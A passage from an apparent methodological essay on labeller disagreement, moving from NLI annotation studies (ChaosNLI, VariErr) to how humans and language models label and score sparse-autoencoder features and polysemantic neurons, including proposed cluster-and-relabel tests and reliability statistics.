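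Most pairs needed only one cluster. But in 20% of pairs, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight, and the models with extra clusters generally predicted the unseen ratings better. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. The test assumes that noise is bell-shaped, so ratings that pile up at one end of the slider could be mistaken for a second cluster. It also can't distinguish a valid minority reading from a mistake that many people share.

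Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether raters disagreed because they had too little context. They showed raters a pair of words, the same words in sentences, or the sentences with a full paragraph around the premise. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Tiredness could explain this rise, but it should not create separate clusters, and the advantage of the multi-cluster model also rose, from 0.11 to 0.21 to 0.22. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part of their study exploratory.

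Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the three NLI labels and collected 100 new annotations for each of 4,645 items to create a dataset called ChaosNLI. They took about two thirds of the items from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing those on which only three of the five original labellers had agreed.

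Two of these items show why five labels are too few. In one, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. In the other, a woman on a bench wears headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Each originally had three votes for entailment and two for neutral. With 100 labels, the parachute item split 50–50, while the headphones item split 93–7 in favour of neutral.

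If only 7% of people would choose entailment for the headphones item, a panel of five would contain exactly three such votes about 0.3% of the time. Such flukes turn up when researchers select divided items from a pool of about 10,000. The majority label changed for 25% of the selected items from SNLI and 32% of those from MNLI. The new instructions may have contributed to these changes. They warned workers that low estimated accuracy could disqualify them, which gives people a reason to choose the answer they expect others to give.

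Nie and colleagues also measured mistakes. They mixed in hidden items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier labellers had agreed, and corrected anyone who got one wrong. Accuracy on these items rose with practice and levelled off at about 92%. The remaining error rate of about 8% is far too low to produce a 50–50 split, unless the divided items were much more confusing than the hidden ones.

### Asking for reasons and reviewing them

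Counting labels cannot show whether a minority has a good reason for its choice. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), labellers wrote down their reasons as they labelled, so nobody had to reconstruct them afterwards. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added a review of the reasons. Four trained labellers gave each of 500 ChaosNLI items one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, each labeller read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without being told who wrote them, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

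The labellers stood by 88.6% of their own reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it for an item later rejected their own reason. By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. For one item, the premise was that a newspaper's price for advertising inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. One person had chosen entailment and another contradiction, but both later rejected their own reasons. The remaining reason was that a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum, so the answer is neutral.

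| Labels kept | Distinct labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose authors stood by them | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that at least two of the other three people accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Both mistakes and ambiguity were therefore common. Part of the rise in alpha comes from the method itself, because removing labels that other people reject is bound to increase agreement. The better evidence for ambiguity is that an average of 1.5 labels per item remained after people had withdrawn the ones they thought were wrong.

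Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data. For items they classed as ambiguous, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high as for other items, but the odds that the labeller later withdrew it were about a third lower. The ambiguity hypothesis predicts both results. However, the ninefold figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from patterns in the same labels.

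Some labellers also rejected far more of their own reasons than others did, and which item they were reviewing made almost no difference once the statistical model accounted for this. A count of admitted mistakes therefore partly measures how self-critical the labellers are.

The newest NLI study, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), used 225 SNLI items whose premises were photo captions. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photo itself, each time giving a label, a reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6. If people had disagreed only because the captions left things out, they should have agreed more after seeing the photos. Disagreement fell for 63 items but rose for 85, with no clear change overall.

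Confidence averaged 5.4 on unanimous items and about 4.7 on those that split three to two. This small drop suggests that most people labelling the divided items were not guessing. Among 850 pairs of judgements on items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted, 157 had the same label but different reasons. Conversely, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports NLI labellers who chose different labels but gave similar reasons, which suggests that they understood the sentences alike but set different boundaries between the labels.

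### Tests that a feature study could borrow

Some feature studies, including the JumpReLU and C²R studies, already collect written reasons. Their labellers could also review each other's reasons, as in VariErr. The three people who labelled BERT's word clusters did settle their disagreements, but that produces a single answer, even where judging each reason separately might have found two answers valid.

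Work on features shows little sign of repeat labelling. The gated-SAE and JumpReLU studies collected one rating per feature, so they had no repeats to compare. Checking whether answers form clusters would require far more people than the two to five who typically judge the same feature. The clusters in PRISM are groups of inputs rather than groups of people's answers.

In the "court" example, these tests would separate the wide labeller from the careless one, which kappa could not do. If asked to label the same passages again, the wide labeller would probably mark the tennis passages again, and could give a reason that the narrow labeller would recognise as a fair reading of the instructions. The careless labeller would have no reason for marking the cooking passages. With 50 labellers, those who read the instructions narrowly and those who read them widely would form two groups, if the researchers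 compared which passages each person marked and not just how many.

Each VariErr labeller spent about 26 hours labelling and 15 hours reviewing, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four combined. Features would take longer because labellers have to read many inputs for each one. A team could still label and review the hundred or so features on which a claim depends, though no team could do so for every feature of a large SAE.

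### When reviewers accept a wrong reason

In cross-review, people can accept a reason that sounds convincing but is wrong, as happened with the newspaper item. The person who chose contradiction argued that the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That person later rejected the argument, but two of the other three accepted it. Reviewers could accept a plausible but wrong explanation of a feature in the same way.

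Whether a reason is accepted also depends on the reviewer. In Chew and colleagues' model, an average reviewer accepts a typical reason about 90% of the time, compared with about 76% for a reviewer one standard deviation stricter and about 97% for one a standard deviation more lenient. Some pairs of people accepted each other's reasons unusually often, which may mean that they shared an interpretation. But Chew and colleagues warn that these pairs may only have shared a shortcut, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences.

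Weber-Genzel and colleagues let labellers, not their peers, judge whether their labels were errors. Peer review still helped identify errors. Of the 100 labels with the least peer support, labellers had withdrawn 47, compared with about 15 in a random selection of 100. Peers accepted 82.8% of the reasons given for labels, a smaller share than labellers accepted of their own. Self-review is not conclusive either, because labellers can cling to a bad argument or drop a good one after reading what everyone else wrote.

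Researchers can answer this objection better in feature studies, because they can test a labeller's reason. If a labeller says that a feature responds to courts of law, the feature should stay inactive on new passages about tennis courts. The activations show whether the labeller's reading fits the feature, so reviewers only have to judge whether it fits the instructions. The new passages should come from several collections of text, since the patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT's neurons changed from one collection to the next. Researchers could also mix in explanations written for other features to measure how easily each reviewer accepts a false reason, much as Nie and colleagues used hidden items to catch careless labellers.

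## Does a split between labellers mean the feature has several meanings?

A split between labellers doesn't show that a feature has several meanings, since labellers can also disagree about a feature with only one. They may also agree about a feature that has several. The number of meanings also depends on what counts as one. A feature that activates on every use of the word "court" has one meaning if we count words, but at least two if we count concepts. Several research teams have tried to find a feature's meanings by sorting the inputs that activate it. Their methods suggest a way to test whether a split comes from the feature, though none of these teams compared its results with disagreements among labellers.

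### One meaning, two descriptions

People often name the same concept at different levels of generality. Suppose a feature activates on passages about spaniels, terriers and greyhounds, and one labeller writes "dogs" while another writes "animals". The descriptions make different predictions about a passage on horses, so at most one can be fully right, but neither labeller has noticed a second meaning. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, the model labeller tended to describe the context of the highlighted words, while the person often named only the concept. Such descriptions can look like a disagreement about the feature when they differ only in how much detail they give.

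Labellers can also split because one names a word and the other names its meaning. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward layer compares the current text with learned vectors, called keys, and a key activates more strongly when the text matches it better. One key in the sixth layer responded most strongly to text that ended in "base" or "bases" and concerned the military. The expert who labelled it recorded both patterns. If two people had given one description each, one might have written "the word *base*" and the other "military bases", and the same inputs would have supported both.

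Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most. Graduate students in language processing then listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25. They classed repeated words or phrases as shallow patterns and shared topics as semantic patterns. They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Shallow patterns dominated the first nine layers, and semantic patterns were more common in the last seven.

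The beginning of a sentence could fit several patterns at once, as the ones about military bases did, so an average of 3.6 patterns per key does not mean 3.6 meanings. We also can't use the average to estimate how often people would disagree, since only one expert labelled each key. Labellers might disagree about a key with four patterns if each could give only one description, but agree completely if they listed every pattern they saw.

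### Several meanings, one description

Labellers can agree on one meaning of a feature and miss its others if all the inputs they see illustrate that one meaning. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. If the strongest activations all come from passages about Socrates, every labeller who sees only those passages will label the feature "Socrates".

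Checking that explanation on randomly chosen text would probably not expose the mistake. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither name. In that case, the explanation correctly predicts that the feature will stay inactive throughout and gets a perfect score.

A real neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL may be a similar case. OpenAI researchers had listed it as "possibly monosemantic". PRISM, a method that describes several groups of activating inputs separately, gave it descriptions that included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

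### The "court" feature as a word detector

The invented "court" feature activates on 12 passages, 8 about law and 4 about tennis, and all 12 contain the word. Asked whether it is "mostly monosemantic", a labeller who thinks of it as a word detector would answer yes, and one who thinks of it as a concept detector would answer no. Both answers fit the 12 passages. New passages that separate the word from its meanings could show which description fits the feature:

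| New passage | If it detects the word | If it detects the two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| "The candidates court young voters" | Activates | Stays inactive |
| "The tribunal rejected the appeal" | Stays inactive | Activates |
| "She won the tennis match with an ace" | Stays inactive | Activates |

The feature might also stay inactive on all three, which would suggest that it needs both the word and one of the two meanings.

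Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, made a similar comparison on a large scale. They used sentences in which people had already marked the sense of each word, and selected 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses. They then paired sentences in four ways: same word and same sense, same word and different sense, different words with the same sense, and different words with different senses. For each pair, they measured how similar the neurons' activations were at the word in question. Their main statistic is

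$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word only}} - M_{\text{same sense only}}}{M_{\text{both the same}} - M_{\text{neither the same}}}$$

where $M$ is the average similarity for each kind of pair. A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does.

The value was positive in every layer of all nine language models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which fits Geva and colleagues' finding that later layers depend less on exact words. Ait Hou and Hwa then examined neurons that scored as polysemantic on standard measures. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons, both inputs contained the same word form, so a labeller could correctly describe both by naming the word.

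The 57% applies only to inputs that contain words with several senses, because Ait Hou and Hwa built their dataset from such words. When they corrected the polysemanticity score for word form, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one GPT-2 layer changed category, and 10.4% on average across layers, so the 57% is not the share of flagged neurons that are really monosemantic. They consider these figures lower bounds, because the correction covered only the 50 clearest detectors of each word. The figures may also be low because some neurons respond to several unrelated words, and those neurons stay polysemantic even if each word counts as a meaning.

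For a typical word with two senses, 18% to 36% of the active SAE features still responded about equally to both, depending on the model and layer. An SAE with four times as many features gave similar results.

A feature that responds equally to two senses of a word does not necessarily detect that word. Ait Hou and Hwa found an SAE feature that failed to distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and concluded that it encodes word form. But the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it cannot specifically detect any one of those words, and it may respond to something that has little to do with word identity.

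Better evidence comes from word detectors, which are neurons that respond consistently to one word and differently to others. These neurons were identified without using sense labels. In GPT-2, 67.3% of them barely distinguished the senses of their word, and only 0.1% distinguished them strongly.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Other methods look for separate groups among a feature's activating inputs. Gupta and Kumar did this for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025). They treated each channel (a detector that the network applies at every position in an image) as one feature.

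For each channel, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to turn every patch into a vector. They then sorted the vectors into between two and five clusters, choosing the number that separated them best, and calculated three scores:

- $S$ measures how tight and well separated the clusters are.
- $Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the dataset's own image categories.
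- $D$ measures how clearly one text label fits each cluster, using the gap between its best and second-best matches among 1,602 phrases.

Any of these can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compared each score with 20 values from randomised data. This is the "null calibration" in the title. If the randomised values for a score $X$ have mean $\mu_X$ and standard deviation $\sigma_X$, then

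$$\hat{X} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(X-\mu_X)/\sigma_X}}, \qquad \mathrm{PSI} = \hat{S}\,\hat{Q}\,\hat{D}$$

The index multiplies the three scores, so a channel needs evidence of all three kinds to score highly. A calibrated score of 0.5 is chance level, so a channel with no structure should have an index of about $0.5^3 = 0.125$.

In the network's last stage, a real channel had a higher index than a randomised one in 98.7% of comparisons, compared with 94.0% in the stage before, where the index was also lower overall. One channel with a high index responded to column-like structures and to foliage, in a ratio of about 54 to 46, while one with a lower index responded consistently to dog faces.

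However, the calibration of $S$ has a problem. Gupta and Kumar describe creating its randomised data by rotating all the vectors together. A rotation preserves the distances between vectors, and therefore the clusters, so the real and randomised scores should be nearly identical. Yet $S$ alone separated real from randomised channels perfectly in the last stage, which the published procedure cannot explain. The other two scores do not depend on that rotation and still separated the channels well, in 93.4% and 87.4% of comparisons. Even so, a stricter control would use the strongest patches for random directions, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that such patches can also share clear patterns.

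The ranking of channels was also unstable. The ranking from 40 patches correlated only 0.42 with the original ranking from 50, and the $D$ scores from two text encoders correlated only 0.21. Whether two clusters count as distinct therefore depends heavily on the model that names them, much as it can depend on the labeller.

Gupta and Kumar also swapped image patches to test ten high-scoring channels. Replacing the most activating patch with another from the same cluster raised the activation, while a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But if a channel has two meanings, patches from either cluster should activate it strongly, so the drop is puzzling. The surrounding image may have affected the result, in which case the experiment shows that the channel is sensitive to the patches but not that it has two independent meanings.

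### PRISM and the number of descriptions

PRISM applies a similar idea to language models. It starts with 1,000 text excerpts spread across the top 1% of a feature's activations. A second model converts the excerpts into vectors, and an algorithm sorts them into five clusters. For each cluster, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from Google, then reads the 20 excerpts that activate the feature most and writes a short description.

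PRISM measures how similar a feature's five descriptions are, and treats low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity. The number of clusters does not indicate how many meanings a feature has, because it is always five.

To test a description, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it and compared the feature's activations on those with its activations on 1,000 ordinary texts. Their score is the probability that a fitting text activates the feature more than an ordinary one does, so chance is 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that writes only one. This comparison favours PRISM because it counts only the best of five attempts. The average over all five was 0.65, almost the same as the earlier method's score.

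A fairer comparison uses descriptions of other features. The best of five such descriptions scored 0.65 and the average was 0.52, so PRISM's descriptions contain information about GPT-2 XL's neurons. The results were much weaker for two sets of SAE features, where the best descriptions scored 0.57 and 0.54 and the averages were 0.51 and 0.43.

Descriptions may also differ because they are bad. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the five descriptions of one neuron were often hardly more alike than descriptions of different neurons. The descriptions averaged only 0.52 on the activation test, so many of them probably do not describe the neurons at all, though the neurons could also be extremely polysemantic.

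Another method gives quite different counts for different models. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a broad explanation of each neuron, split it into separate conditions and group those conditions by meaning. This gave an average of 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in two of the models studied and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer. These counts may be inflated, because the first step deliberately keeps every plausible pattern, and no human checked them. Revising the explanations in response to their scores improved their predictions but didn't change the counts, because the meanings had already been counted.

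### DAME and the features that matter most

Zhang and Wang's method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), tests one explanation per feature. It is designed to avoid the problem with Socrates and Los Angeles, in which a random sample never activates the feature. It also checks whether the features that contribute most to an SAE's output are as easy to explain as the rest. A feature's *dominance* on an input $x$ is its share of the total activation,

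$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. Zhang and Wang averaged this over many inputs, ranked the features and sampled 20 from each quarter of the ranking. A language model then saw the 20 texts that activated each feature most and explained the feature in at most 15 words.

The test uses other texts, divided into groups with high, middle and low activation. A judge, also a language model, reads the explanation and one text from each group, then ranks the three texts by how strongly they should activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of 20 such rankings that the judge gets entirely right. Random guessing would get one in six right on average.

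Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. On average, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% and the rest scored 64.1%. The most dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs. A separate test used artificial data built from 128 known concepts, so it needed no judge. In 71 of 105 SAEs trained on these data, the dominant features were significantly less tied to a single concept than the others.

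The difference on real models is small, and it may not hold for larger ones. In SAEs for three sizes of the language model Qwen3, the dominant features did worse in 42% to 50% of cases, about what we would expect if dominance had no effect. The figure was 75% for a larger Gemma model.

Zhang and Wang acknowledge that DAME does not measure how many meanings a feature has. As with other explanation scores, a low score may only reflect a poor explanation or a weak judge, and a polysemantic feature can score well if the explanation names all its meanings.

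Scores of this kind also call for caution for a more general reason. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) proved that the lowest polysemanticity an SAE can achieve never rises when it is allowed more active features or larger reconstruction errors. They used this result to check nine existing measures on SAEs for Gemma. When one SAE in a pair had both fewer active features and a smaller error, they expected it to score as more polysemantic.

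On one common type of SAE, a score based on a language model's judgement of explanations ranked 89% of pairs in the opposite order. The best of the nine measures did so for 35%, and random scores would do so for about half. These figures make it risky to use a good explanation score as evidence that a feature has only one meaning. They don't prove that the measures are wrong, because the theorem is about the least polysemantic SAE possible, and a trained SAE may be far from that.

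### A cluster-and-relabel test

To find out whether a particular split comes from the feature, researchers could combine PRISM's clusters with independent human labels:

1. Collect inputs from across the feature's activation range and from several collections of text, since patterns can change from one collection to another.
2. Ask at least three people to describe the feature from a mixed sample. Their answers measure the original split.
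3. Sort the inputs into clusters automatically, before anyone looks at the descriptions.
4. Give each cluster to at least three new labellers who have not seen the other clusters. Show them as many inputs as the first group saw.
5. Ask judges who do not know which cluster each description came from to decide which descriptions match.
6. Find new inputs that fit only one of the descriptions and check whether they activate the feature.

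The last step is essential because clustering puts similar inputs together, which makes labellers more likely to agree whatever the feature represents. Running the same procedure on a few random directions would show how much agreement clustering produces by itself.

| What the new labellers do | Likely explanation of the original split |
|---|---|
| They agree within clusters, and unrelated descriptions from different clusters each predict new activations | The feature has several meanings, and the first labellers noticed different ones |
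| They agree within clusters, and one broader description predicts new activations better than the separate ones do | The feature has one general meaning, which the first labellers described in different ways |
| They split in the same way within every cluster, for example between a word and its meaning | The labellers understand the task differently |
| They split within clusters without any clear pattern | The clusters still mix meanings, the feature has no visible pattern, or the labellers are careless |

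The feature that activates on dogs shows why the second outcome needs new inputs. Its clusters might contain spaniels, terriers and greyhounds, and the new labellers would give each a different name. If the feature also activates on poodles, only the label "dogs" predicts this.

The test is also useful when the first labellers agreed. If they all wrote "Socrates", but the new labellers describe one cluster as "Los Angeles" and new passages about the city activate the feature, the first labellers missed a second meaning.

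One person has already tried part of this by naming PRISM's clusters for six features. With only one labeller there was no split, so the exercise could not show whether clustering would remove one. Three labellers per cluster would produce 90 descriptions for the same six features, or 1,500 for a hundred features.

For the "court" feature, clustering by meaning would probably put the 8 law passages in one group and the 4 tennis passages in another. New labellers might then write "courts of law" and "tennis courts", and the split would disappear. But a feature that detects the word "court" would produce the same result as one with two meanings, because the clustering sorts the passages by topic whatever the feature responds to. Distinguishing these possibilities requires new passages, such as the one about candidates who court young voters. Ait Hou and Hwa likewise recommend checking whether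 a feature's strongest inputs share a word and, if they do, testing whether the feature distinguishes the word's senses.

Clustering would still help if the labellers marked passages instead of writing descriptions. The researchers would see that the narrow and wide labellers disagree only about tennis, so they would know which part of the instructions to clarify.

The test can also miss a second meaning when two concepts usually appear together. Mencattini and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, an SAE with too few features can reduce its error by replacing a feature for one concept with a feature for both whenever more than half of the inputs that contain the first concept also contain the second. A feature might combine "judge" and "jury" in this way. Labellers could then split between the two words while looking at the same passages, and clustering would not separate the meanings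 because most passages would contain both. The researchers would need passages that mention judges or juries but not both, and might have to write them themselves.

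## How much disagreement does the task itself create?

Some disagreement comes from decisions that researchers leave to the labellers. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers agreed much less about the same 40 features when the question changed. In an experiment on hate speech, detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement between labellers. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with people who label features. In tests of automated labelling, a feature's score can change a great deal when only the examples change.

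### What feature-labelling tasks leave open

Labellers have to choose how general a description should be and what kind of pattern it should name. The crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* often named a theme, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as "plural nouns". The paper calls this a bias in the study's design and suggests trying other instructions. The crowdworkers were all machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and according to the paper, a random sample of people would probably have varied more.

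Labellers can describe a feature by the text that activates it or by its effect on what the model writes next. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation, though the text that activates it has no simple pattern. A labeller who sees only the activating text might call this feature uninterpretable, while one who sees the output could name it easily.

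Instructions also differ on whether weak activations count. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, labellers decided whether a feature had an explanation "in particular for its highest activating examples". In *Jumping Ahead*, labellers saw examples from the whole activation range and had to decide for themselves how many exceptions "mostly monosemantic" allowed.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to people who see only the examples that activate them most strongly. They therefore divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and scored each interval separately. The higher intervals fitted the interpretations better than the lower ones. Two labellers who saw this pattern could give different verdicts if one disregarded the poor fits at the bottom of the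 range and the other counted them against the interpretation.

The choice of examples can change a description even if the labeller stays the same. Paulo and colleagues used a language model to describe features. When they gave it only the examples that activated a feature most strongly, its descriptions tended to be concise and to miss part of what the feature responds to. When they gave it examples from every tenth of the activation range, its descriptions were sometimes too broad to be useful.

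"Interpretable" can also mean different things, since people may be able to predict a feature's activations without being able to name it, or the reverse. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) tested both abilities on SAE features from six image models. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where, and an artificial image designed to activate it. In one experiment, they clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new image. In another, they described the feature in words.

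The models whose features people located more accurately also tended to get more fitting descriptions (r = 0.84). This correlation compares averages for only six models, so it doesn't show that people who can locate a particular feature can also name it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found less consistency among automated measures for image models. The established measures correlated neither with one another nor with a score based on predicting activations from an explanation.

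### Prescriptive and descriptive tasks

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways of setting up a labelling task. In a *prescriptive* task, researchers choose one reading, write it into guidelines and train labellers to apply it. In a *descriptive* task, they ask labellers for their own views, so the labels work like survey responses. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people's views of hate speech differ needs descriptive ones.

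The meaning of a disagreement depends on whether the researchers chose a prescriptive or a descriptive task. In a prescriptive task, disagreement is a fault to correct, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. In a descriptive task, it may be a mistake, or it may be a real difference of opinion, which is what the researchers wanted to record.

To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

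| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Same as control | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Pairs of people disagreed 27.5% of the time in the control group and 6.3% of the time in the prescriptive group, so disagreement was 77% lower with the detailed guidelines. People who received the short definition, however, agreed no more than those who gave their personal views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them.

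The published figures imply that the less common label made up about 17% of the prescriptive group's answers, compared with about 20% of the descriptive group's, so the prescriptive group did not reach agreement by giving nearly every post the same label. High agreement still does not show that the guidelines define hate speech well.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guidelines they relied on for each item. Researchers could then tell whether the remaining disagreements arose because labellers relied on different guidelines, which would suggest that the guidelines conflict, or because they applied the same guideline differently.

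### Published instructions for rating features

Researchers who collect feature ratings usually want to learn about the features, not the labellers' opinions, so their tasks should be prescriptive. But their instructions often contain a factual question and little guidance on how to answer it, like those for the control group in the hate-speech experiment. The gated-SAE study acknowledges that researchers have no consensus on how to judge whether a feature is interpretable. The two raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* set themselves a "relatively high bar", but they inspected the features together, so their results cannot show whether they would have set the same bar separately.

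The rubric in *Towards Monosemanticity* is more detailed. The labeller forms an interpretation and then awards points for:

- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- how well the most strongly activating tokens fit it (0–5)
- how well it fits the tokens that the feature makes more likely as output (0–3)
- a clear gap in strength between output tokens that fit and those that don't (0–1)
- how specific the interpretation is (0–3)

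The maximum score is 14, because the extra point depends on misfits and a perfect score for the output tokens leaves none. The rubric is prescriptive in form because every labeller follows the same steps, but much of its content is descriptive. For example, the instruction "On a scale of 0–3, rate your confidence in this interpretation" is about the labeller. The instructions also leave labellers to decide what counts as a specific interpretation and whether a shared word is a concept.

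People's confidence may be a poor guide to whether they understand a feature. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study were most confident when describing features from the image model DINOv2. Yet of the six models, clicks were least accurate and descriptions agreed least for DINOv2's features.

Adding the points can also hide a disagreement. Suppose two labellers apply the rubric to the "court" feature, with its passages about law and tennis. One writes "the word *court*" and gives it 5 for fit and 1 for specificity. The other writes "courts of law" and gives it 3 for each. Both subtotals are 6, although the labellers disagree about what the feature responds to.

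One author, who didn't know which units were neurons, did all the scoring for Bricken and colleagues, so their results could not reveal such disagreements. The median score was 12 for the intervals of SAE features and 0 for neurons. A stricter or more lenient labeller probably wouldn't close a gap that large, but could easily change how many features pass a given threshold.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a later rubric that settles more of these questions in advance. A judge sees ten texts that strongly activate a feature. The feature passes if a stable concept explains at least six of them and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, fully explains the pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues' labellers needed only three matching sentences out of ten to report a pattern.

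The "court" feature would probably fail this test, because the presence of one word accounts for every example. Under the *Towards Monosemanticity* rubric, the explanation "the word *court*" could get full marks for fit. Two teams could therefore apply their rubrics correctly and still report different shares of interpretable features.

### When the labellers are language models

The most detailed study of how such choices affect scores, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), uses language models as labellers instead of people. It has a model explain SAE features and a model score the explanations, then repeats the process, changing one part at a time. The results show how stable automated scores are, but they cannot be used to estimate how often people would disagree.

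The features came from SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. The researchers aimed to score about 250 active features in each experiment. Google's Gemini Flash scored every explanation, using four methods:

- **Simulation:** the correlation between predicted and true activations, token by token.
- **Detection:** the scorer decides which texts activate the feature. The score measures how well it separates activating from non-activating texts, with 0.5 as chance.
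- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Purity:** the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the explanation, and the score is high if the texts that express it activate the feature most.

The researchers varied the collection of texts, or corpus, using the Pile (on which both SAEs had been trained), web texts from C4, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. To vary the examples, they made five random draws of 10 texts each from the 100 that activated a feature most. They also compared two explainer models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and scored three paraphrases of each explanation alongside the original.

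They measured consistency with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), defined as

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance that comes from lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores for the same feature. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the researchers change the procedure. At 0, the scores contain no lasting difference between features. An estimate can fall slightly below 0 when one feature's scores vary more than chance would predict from the differences between features. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is good.

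In the table, the value for Pythia-160M comes before the slash and the value for Apertus-8B after it.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
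| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable method overall. On Pythia-160M, its ICC was 0.82 across paraphrases and 0.75 across explainers, but only 0.18 across draws of examples. Consistent differences between features therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variance when only the examples changed. The ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as they would by chance.

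The ICCs of 0.18 for draws and 0.82 for paraphrases exaggerate how much more draws matter, because an ICC also depends on how much the features differ. Detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.11 in the paraphrase experiment but only 0.06 in the draw experiment. Multiplying each by $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{ICC}}$ gives the typical variation within a feature, which is about 0.05 in both. Comparing draws with explainers is fairer, since the scores in those two experiments had a similar spread. The variation within a feature was about 0.03 in the explainer experiment, so changing the draw moved detection scores nearly twice as much as changing the explainer did.

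Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrase results may also be inflated, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases.

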